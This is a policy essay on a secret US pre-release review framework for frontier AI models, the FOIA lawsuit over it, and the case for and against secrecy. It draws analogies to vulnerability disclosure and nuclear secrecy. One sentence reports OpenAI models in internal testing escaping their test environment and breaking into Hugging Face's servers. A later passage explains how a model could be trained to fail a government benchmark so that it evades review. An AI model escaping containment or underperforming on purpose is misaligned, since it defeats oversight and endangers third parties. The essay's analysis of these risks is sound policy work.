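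Multiple sources told Axios on the day of the meeting that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same from a person familiar with the briefing. In September, one of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

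This test is looser than the one in the order, which covers models that reach a threshold of cyber capability. "National security risks" could also include a model that helps people make biological weapons. The framework may rely on the NSA's threshold without stating it. The vague wording would then matter less, because a developer could ask whether its model is covered. But the developer would have to ask about each new model and couldn't plan until it had an answer.

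The framework does not cover open models, and Axios' sources say it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. However, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials at the August 4 meeting said they were considering whether to include open models.

Axios' sources said the review would involve high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on access by "employees", but it is unclear whose employees they meant. Nolan took this to suggest that the developer's own staff would lose some access to the model during the review, and Protect Democracy's memorandum gives the same interpretation. If that is right, the framework would restrict the company's own work, since AI developers use their unreleased models for research and engineering. The order supports a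 narrower reading, in which the limits apply to federal employees. It lists insider risk among the conditions on the government's access, and restricting which federal employees can use a company's unreleased model would be an ordinary way to meet that condition.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to public release. Testers therefore see a model that is nearly finished, with its safeguards in place, but only after the developer has been using it internally, perhaps for months. In July, OpenAI models that were still in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of nearly finished models would have come too late to prevent that. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' September account.

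No single office runs the reviews. Axios' sources said various administration officials would take part, and Gao (2026), in Yicai's Chinese-language *White House Summons AI Giants to Closed-Door Meeting*, names three leaders: National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A company with a complaint may therefore have trouble finding out who can settle it. Sources told Axios in September that companies still did not know how they should approach the government or who would have access to their models.

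The White House has not disclosed whether foreign governments can be among the trusted partners. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

### Why the White House kept it private, and who objected

In August, the White House gave almost no explanation for withholding the framework. The official who spoke about not broadcasting unclassified things asserted a right to withhold it but did not explain why the White House had done so. Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, did not want comments from outside researchers, or had some other motive. She quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling". The government first gave a formal reason almost three months later, when a court case obliged it to.

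Smaller developers and those that build open models fear, according to Nolan, that the scheme will steer customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might well prefer the one whose model federal testers had examined, even if the framework awards no certificate. Companies that work with open weights told her they did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the document.

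Nolan also reports the view that the exclusion helps open developers, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles while they try to catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition. If so, the exclusion would be intended to help open developers.

Both views can be right. An open developer outside the scheme avoids a wait of up to 30 days, but because it can't read the framework, it has to guess whether its exemption will last. Publishing the framework would remove that uncertainty without imposing the wait. A small company that is building a closed model and has never been invited may be in the weakest position. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, but such a company has no published threshold to check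 itself against. The White House responds that it has been talking to "many more" companies than the three largest developers, and the presence of smaller ones on August 4 partly supports this.

### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went further, arguing to Gao that once the White House decides a model poses a security risk, the company has no real room to refuse. The government has at least three ways to make refusal difficult.

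The US government is a very large customer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, likewise describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. An agency could make review a condition of a contract, which would need no new law and would bind only companies that wanted the contract. No such condition is publicly known. But developers have seen the government use its buying power against one of them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on September 3. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, had nothing to do with refusing a review.

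An export control letter is a harsher possibility. Anthropic had received one in June, and Kessler, the head of BIS, later reminded developers of the bureau's tools in his testimony to Congress. Counting only the days lost can make refusing a review look better than it is. If refusal carried a one-in-ten chance of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, the expected loss would be less than two days, compared with as many as 30 days of review. But a day of shutdown harms a developer far more than a day of delay, because paying customers lose a product they depend on and some of them leave. The next shutdown might also last much longer than 18 days. And a developer can use the review period to finish work it had to do anyway, so cooperating may delay it very little.

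Early access can serve as a reward. The trusted partners can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same model, and can build products on it before their competitors do. Developers want to offer this to their best customers. Under the framework, they choose the partners together with officials, which gives a bank or a software company a reason to stay on good terms with both. But the order doesn't prevent a developer from skipping the framework and giving early access to customers it chooses itself, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos 5 to a group of partners in June. Early access gives officials leverage only if developers believe that officials would object to a private preview.

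The text of the order, however, uses the word "voluntary", disclaims any mandatory licence, and attaches no penalty to refusal. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, which would not be a concern if they had no choice. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on October 1 Cairncross, the official most closely associated with the framework, warned against overregulating AI and called for deeper collaboration with industry, remarks that do not suggest he is building a licensing regime. On this reading, a company that declines has broken no rule, and if the government wants to stop its model, it must meet the legal test of some other power, such as the finding of unacceptable risk that an export control letter requires.

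The order itself cannot compel developers to cooperate. But clause (c) limits only how people may read section 3, and section 5(a) leaves the government's other powers unchanged. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider all of the government's powers together, including one that the courts can barely review. A case in which a developer declined a review, launched its model and faced no consequences would settle whether cooperation is voluntary in practice, but none of the reporting on the framework describes one.

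### GOLD EAGLE

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may be scanning the same software without knowing it. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute the fixes. The Treasury leads it with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in Homeland Security. It has no role in deciding whether a developer may release a model.

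Participation is voluntary here too, and much about the framework is private. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the White House named no participating company, published no terms and identified no legal authority. The framework appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. As of September 1, that protection was due to expire at the end of the month, and the Senate had passed a bill to extend it to December 11. A senior official had said that without the protection "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

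### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved, the legal authority for the framework, and the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It also asked the agencies to respond quickly, because new models were going through the review every few weeks and the records would soon be out of date. The cyber director's office answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not answer in time.

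Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal court in Washington and asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and to release the records or justify withholding them by September 30. In its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that frontier models should be rigorously tested but that the public has no reason to trust that the administration is acting in good faith.

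The first records arrived quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes them as 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy with nearly everything blacked out. They did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of these records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on November 2. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on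 Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it worked from the government's letter and the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record and gives the grounds for withholding it.

The index lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Record | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (7 pages) | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
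| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authorities (7 pages) | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners (46 pages) | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and the government's letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, which Protect Democracy had taken as an admission that the framework was unclassified, but the remark was too general to settle the question. The framework may have been classified from the beginning, in which case everyone who read it at the White House should have had a security clearance, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows an agency to classify a record after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only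 document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A judge could ask which happened. Judges seldom overrule an agency on the harm disclosure would do, but they can check whether it followed the procedure.

Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, in this case the 2015 Act on which GOLD EAGLE depends. That Act protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Officials wrote the framework, so the claim to this exemption looks weak unless the document repeats what companies told them.

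Under Exemption 5, the government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The deliberations privilege protects officials' debates before a decision, so it fits a draft order much better than a finished framework that the White House has already discussed with outside companies. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so the government would probably rely on it if the others failed.

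When asked about legal authority, the government produced only one record, the May draft of the executive order, which includes an exchange between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That draft dates from before Trump signed the order and more than two months before the framework was complete. A purely voluntary scheme may not need much more, since the government doesn't need a statute to accept a company's invitation to test its product, but the draft would be weak support for anything compulsory.

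The 28 messages may be the most informative records in the index, even though their contents are withheld. All but one are emails, and the other is a Commerce Department letter. They told AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared to access a covered model before release. The government withholds them under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, on the grounds that the names come from customer lists the developers had submitted. That is plausible, because companies usually keep such lists private. The claim that the messages are also classified is less plausible, because officials do not ordinarily email classified information to private companies.

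The description also bears on whether the government approved OpenAI's partners in June or merely received their names. It refers to partners "cleared" for access, which suggests approval. The index does not name the developers, so OpenAI may not be among them, but the first message dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began. That was more than a month before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the document meant to explain how to do so.

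No ruling on any of these exemptions was known as of early December 2026. The index describes no document as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so the agencies either have no such document or did not find it.

### Has the review changed any release since August?

The clearest case of a review under the new arrangements is GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cyber capability. On September 2, the day before the launch, Sam Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said this in an interview with Lutnick, whose department had imposed and then lifted the controls on Anthropic in June, so he had strong reason not to criticize the review.

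OpenAI then released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in OpenAI's own Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it within days. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

None of the reports attributes the limits to the government, although they resemble those on GPT-5.6 in June, which officials had requested. Semafor says businesses needed time to deal with vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards on any model it rates as Critical. OpenAI disclosed the government's June request in a statement printed by The National (2026). If officials had made the same request in September, OpenAI could have disclosed that too, though it might have been less willing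 to after working with them for three months.

The index's last message to a developer is dated September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch, so officials were still clearing partners for some covered model that month. That model could have been an unreleased one from OpenAI or any other developer. Public evidence shows that Astra was reviewed and that OpenAI limited its release, but it does not show that the two were connected.

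## What reasons are there to keep such a control secret?

A government can give six reasons for keeping a control on an AI model secret. Publishing the control could point attackers to an unfixed flaw, let developers tune their models to a test, expose intelligence sources, show rivals what to work on, start a rush to copy or buy the model, or make companies less willing to share information. All six can justify hiding technical details, usually for a limited time. They give much less support for hiding that a rule exists, and almost none for hiding its legal basis.

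These are examples of information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as risks that true information will cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spreads. Details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus are a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without any details, because a capable engineer who hears that something is possible may work out how to do it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already public and so saves an adversary from having to search for it. A government can deal with a data hazard by publishing a rule and withholding the data, but an idea or attention hazard can make it risky to reveal that a control exists at all.

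Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to hide it. Convergence Analysis later wrote *What are information hazards* to correct common misunderstandings of the term. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to weigh the harms and benefits for AI research by asking whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get people to adopt it. They deliberately left out non-security benefits of openness, such as civilian control over research.

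### Pointing attackers to an unfixed flaw

When a government restricts a model because someone has bypassed its safeguards, a full explanation would teach other people how to do it. If officials delay a model because it has found unfixed flaws in hospital software, a full explanation would reveal those flaws to attackers. Secrecy helps if attackers don't know about the flaw and would struggle to find it, and if someone is working on a fix.

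Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to work because patches can be written quickly and distributed automatically over the internet, and because attackers would often have found the flaw anyway. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI is less like software than people had assumed. AI misuse often exploits social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

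In 2026, software makers can patch the flaws that a model finds in their products, and a developer can patch a bypass in a model that runs on its own servers. But a bypass in an open-weight model is more like the master key, since nobody can fix every copy. Officials would have to keep the bypass secret for as long as anyone used the model, while many people were looking for it.

Secrecy also works better against some attackers than others. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Many criminals fit that description, but not the foreign military intelligence services that Lutnick cited in June, which are among the most likely to find a bypass on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe would answer that a government should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

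This argument had a more serious problem in the Anthropic case. Hiding a flaw from attackers makes sense only if the defender knows about it, and Anthropic says the June letter gave the company no details of the flaw. Once the model was offline, nobody could use the bypass on it, so the details were dangerous only if the bypass also worked on other models.

This reason supports withholding evidence until there is a fix, but officials and companies can usually reveal the rest. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of new flaws, over 99% of them were still unpatched, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The public learned that the flaws existed but not where they were, and Anthropic gave the model to 11 named organisations and about 40 others so they could start repairs.

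US officials did something similar with encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, three agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies did not describe the discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a day later Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to identify the affected algorithms. Even these limited statements are an idea hazard, because cryptographers everywhere now know that there is something to find. But officials could hardly ask the operators of sensitive networks to hurry without telling them anything.

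### How long should officials wait?

Some simple arithmetic shows when secrecy about a flaw stops being worthwhile. Suppose a flaw takes T days to fix in secret. On each day, attackers who don't yet know about it have a chance p of finding it, and they can use it from the next day. The first day is then safe, the second is safe with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These add up to (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p expected safe days. The rest are exposed:

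expected exposed days = T − (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

Suppose a flaw takes 20 days to fix in secret, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding it each day. On average, they will be able to use it for about 7 days before it is fixed. If the daily chance is 15%, the average is about 14 days. Now suppose publishing the flaw would bring in enough engineers to fix it in 10 days, but attackers could use it on all 10. Secrecy then leaves less exposure than publication if the daily chance is 5%, but more if it is 15%. The two policies give the same expected exposure when the chance is just over 8%.

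Officials can also announce that a flaw exists without describing it. Suppose the announcement pushes the software's maker to repair the flaw in 15 days instead of 20, but also doubles attackers' daily chance of finding it from 5% to 10%. The expected exposure is still about 7 days. If the announcement raises the attackers' chance by less than that, the expected exposure is lower than under complete secrecy.

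Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, works roughly this way. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the affected product and its maker within about a week of reporting a flaw. It withholds the technical details until a 90-day deadline, or up to 30 days longer if a fix arrives in time, so that users can install it. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Under the formula, secrecy should be shorter when attackers become more likely to find a flaw themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

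The formula counts days but doesn't measure damage. Ten days in which every criminal knows about a flaw could be much worse than 14 in which one intelligence service uses it quietly. On the other hand, disclosure lets people switch off the affected system. The formula also assumes that no attacker knows about the flaw at the start. SecurityWeek cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that attackers exploit flaws, on average, seven days before public disclosure. That average presumably covers only the flaws that attackers did exploit, so it doesn't show how many stayed safely secret.

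The formula also leaves out the time users take to install a fix. According to the same article, the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting is 43 days. Users are exposed during this delay even if the flaw was repaired in secret, because the released patch shows attackers where to look.

Finally, a disclosure deadline affects how fast companies fix the next flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one software company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another released security updates twice as often. The team has extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that it kept secret for 216 days. Officials who withhold a flaw without setting a deadline give up this way of pressing companies to fix flaws faster.

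### Tests that developers could train for

If the NSA published the tasks in its cyber benchmark, a developer could train a model to fail them and so avoid the government review that a high score brings. The model could then pass as harmless and still be able to attack real networks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* suggests that attackers could also use a detailed benchmark as a roadmap for improving their own systems. Publishing a threshold lets companies design products to stay within it, as Nvidia did when it designed its H20 chip to meet the export limits.

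A detector can lose its value in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a University of Washington model that wrote fake news and could also detect it. When its creators filtered out the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many such articles. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do this filtering.

All of this depends on being able to change the score without changing the ability, which is easier when the test is narrower. But a secret test may be a poor one, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that the order gives independent evaluators no apparent role in the benchmarking.

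A sensible compromise would be for the NSA to publish the abilities it tests and the kind of result that leads to a review but keep the tasks secret, much as driving test candidates know which skills will be assessed but not the exact route. Whether to publish the exact threshold for review is less clear. If it were public, a developer could tune a model to stay just below it. But the framework lets developers ask whether a model is covered, so a developer could find the approximate threshold by asking about several versions. Secrecy may therefore do more to keep the threshold from companies that have no contact with the NSA than to stop the companies most able to evade it.

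### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, announced a classifier that looks for signs that someone is using Claude to help develop a nuclear weapon, but they kept its details restricted. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the announcement on August 21, 2025.

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, which means attacking it to find out what dangerous help it would give. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it. The public knows that the classifier exists, who built it and what it is for, but not what is on the list.

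The NNSA could not share some classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they also had to test the classifier without exchanging either. Anthropic generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that the NNSA supplied. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

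The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were a little over 300 prompts in total, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% or 4% of harmless prompts could still get all 80 right. That error rate would matter in real use, where most conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless.

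The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations, flagging some that were only about recent events in the Middle East. Anthropic says that another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The company gives no error rate for real traffic.

The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Briefly hiding a safeguard's existence can therefore make a test fairer. The case for keeping the NNSA's list restricted for longer is strong, because defenders have little use for knowledge about building nuclear weapons. As Shevlane and Dafoe observe, a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. But the announcement itself revealed little, and a company that wants a similar safeguard now knows it can ask the NNSA.

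### Intelligence sources and state capabilities

Officials may have learned that a foreign army plans to use a model by intercepting its messages or recruiting an informant in its ranks. If they publish the evidence, the army can change its codes or hunt for the informant. Publishing a benchmark built on the NSA's own attack methods would similarly reveal what the agency can do. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard because the information strengthens an adversary who learns it.

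Protecting intelligence sources is a reason for secrecy only if the evidence comes from a secret source and officials can't describe it without revealing that source. In June the reported trigger was research by Amazon, and it is hard to see how describing that research would have exposed an intelligence source. But outsiders usually can't check an agency's claim that disclosure would expose a source, and the agency may have its own reasons for wanting secrecy.

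The US government has long faced this conflict over software flaws. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can report the flaw so that the maker fixes it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The government chooses between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), officials should disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it.

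The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objects that officials can't answer most of the procedure's questions, such as how likely an attacker is to discover the same flaw. This likelihood is p in the timing example, where the answer depended heavily on it. The ACLU also argues that too many of the officials making the decisions come from intelligence and law enforcement, and that they will tend to favour keeping flaws secret. The NSA's role in the AI framework raises a similar concern, because its spies could use the flaws that covered models find.

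Even the rules of this process used to be secret. The U.S. government (2015) released a copy of an earlier policy that had classified paragraphs. In 2017 the White House published the unclassified parts of a new charter, including the membership of the board that decides, and said accountability was important for public confidence. An attacker who reads the charter learns how officials decide but nothing about the flaws they keep secret.

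The results are still mostly secret. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten from earlier years that it had reconsidered. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the makers later patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that a classified report gives the congressional intelligence committees the number of flaws agencies submitted and the number they excluded from the process. Without those numbers, the public can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction.

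AI will probably make the choice more frequent. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process has to change because AI will soon uncover a huge number of unknown flaws. A government team with access to a frontier model for 30 days could find many of them itself.

### What rivals learn

A government that publicly restricts a model because of one particular ability helps adversaries narrow their search for ways to misuse AI. Officials may also want to avoid a public dispute. If the United States announces that it is keeping a model from China, the Chinese government may feel obliged to retaliate, whereas it might not respond to an undisclosed restriction.

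Rivals often already know what secrecy would hide, though. In 2019 OpenAI publicly described its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Rivals today need even less help. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities. And the US government can't hide its interest in cyber capability, because it announced that interest in Executive Order 14409.

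Secrecy can even attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices one may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Fable 5 was a popular product, and its sudden disappearance drew far more attention than a published rule would have.

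A government that fears retaliation could take a milder step than secrecy and publish the control without naming the country it has in mind. The foreign government will still find out when its companies lose access, but it may be under less pressure to respond. Secrecy also carries a commercial risk. In an August letter that Campus Technology describes, five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones. If so, a secret control could help the rivals that officials were worried about.

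This reason mostly supports keeping secret which ability alarmed officials, and only when the ability is new enough that rivals may not have thought of it.

### A rush to copy or buy

If a government announces that it will restrict a model in 30 days, people have a month to get what they can from it. The danger is greatest with open weights, because people can download them and keep them. Users of a hosted model can't do that, but they can spend the month having it search for flaws or distilling it. A developer might also bring forward an open-weight release to beat the deadline.

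A government can avoid all this by making the control take effect on publication, as BIS did with its November rule on data centres, and this is no harder to do for a model.

A standing rule doesn't cause a rush either. If the law already requires a licence for any model above a certain score, a new model needs one as soon as it reaches that score, so customers have no time to stock up. The fear of a rush therefore justifies hiding a planned measure for the days or weeks before it takes effect, but not afterwards.

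### Companies' own secrets

Government testers depend on developers for much of what they know about a model. A developer that expects leaks will share as little as it can, because a frank account of a failed safeguard could help competitors and frighten customers. The earlier VEP policy accounted for this problem by letting officials protect some unclassified information as "Protected Critical Infrastructure Information". The AI companies behind the December warning about encryption likewise took their discoveries to the government while the details were still secret.

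People who have to fix a flaw may also want some control over who hears about it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI, which lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of them first. The plan draws on a recent case involving the programming language PHP.

Confidentiality matters most when companies can choose whether to share information. A law could require them to report, though they could still answer questions narrowly. But a promise of confidentiality covers embarrassing information as well as valuable information. For example, a hospital would want to know if a model it uses had failed a government test, and the developer would have a strong incentive to call the result confidential.

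Companies' confidentiality is a reason to withhold only the information they give officials. Officials wrote the rules themselves, so publishing them breaks no confidence. If a measure concerns an unannounced product, officials may also have to withhold the company's name until the product is released, since naming the company could reveal it.

### Hiding details and hiding rules

A rule written in advance for a whole class of models doesn't have to mention any particular flaw, informant or company, so officials can publish it without exposing any. The main exception is the pass mark of a test. The US framework may contain sensitive details, as the government maintains, but a definition of covered models, a timetable and a list of the officials responsible would be of little use to an attacker, and the government could black out the rest. The five senators made a similar request when they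 asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

An order about one model is harder to publish safely. Suppose a single laboratory has a model that can break a widely used cipher. If the government orders the laboratory to delay the model, cryptographers could infer from the order that the cipher has a weakness, even if the order gives no reasons. Officials might then be right to hide the order until network operators had replaced the cipher. Yet in December, US and British officials announced the existence of real cryptographic discoveries, partly because they needed operators to move faster.

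There is no comparable reason to keep the legal basis secret. It is normally a reference to a published statute or regulation, and an adversary who reads it learns only that officials believe they have the power to act. Lutnick's June letter cited two legal grounds, and it is hard to see how a foreign intelligence service could have used them. Officials may dislike that citing a law makes an order easier to challenge in court, but that does not endanger national security. If a government lawyer's opinion mentions secret facts, the government can remove them and publish the reasoning.

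## What do secret controls on nuclear knowledge, inventions and exports show?

Since the 1940s, governments have kept nuclear designs, some patent applications and the workings of export committees secret. Some of these secrets held for years, but there is little evidence that secrecy alone slowed rivals for long. The people bound by it had few ways to challenge it.

### Secret from the moment it exists

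Government information usually becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is classified automatically. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data. As quoted in Physics World, the act included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" in this category, along with data on making nuclear fuel and using it for power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has much the same definition, and data stay in the category until officials remove them.

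The definition covers data regardless of who produced it. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home from textbooks may create a government secret by writing it down. In *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein describes such information as "born secret", though he presents this as an interpretation the wording allows. The 1954 Act forbids the physicist to pass the design on if she has reason to believe someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

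The government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, according to Steven Aftergood's *Nuclear Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2021). Aftergood, of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls the policy of classifying such information constitutionally questionable.

The secret of the atomic bomb did not last long. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But secrecy may never have been the main obstacle to building one. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea involved no secrets, and in 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Wellerstein argues that such releases helped to maintain secrecy, because officials who had published some facts could more easily insist on withholding others.

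Officials later decided that much of the category didn't need protection. Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of US nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stocks, and most of the classified research on one approach to fusion. Aftergood, who had a minor role in this initiative, concludes that choosing an agency head who believes in openness does more than rewording a policy. He concedes that O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors.

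### The hydrogen bomb article

Bethe did think that the hydrogen bomb was a real secret, and in 1979 the government went to court to protect it. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had explained how the bomb worked in an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that Morland had no security clearance and no access to restricted data.

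According to the first ruling in the case, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. On March 7, the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary ban on March 9 and, on March 26, a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

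The magazine's main defence was that Morland's facts were already public and that any diligent person could have found them. The government answered that some were not public, and that even public facts could become restricted when combined. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or had ever classified it. In a sworn statement for the government, Bethe said that the public literature did not reveal the design in the article. Warren agreed that some of the vital concepts were not public.

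He wrote that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it was a recipe, because a bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom in a way that could be put right later, while wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war.

Warren weighed how bad each mistake would be but said little about how likely it was. He himself found that the article affected only how quickly a few countries might get the bomb. A judge who reasons this way will tend to side with the government whenever it describes a large enough disaster. In Warren's defence, he had no good way to estimate the odds. Distinguished scientists had given sworn statements on both sides, and he had decided that appointing his own experts would only add more opinions.

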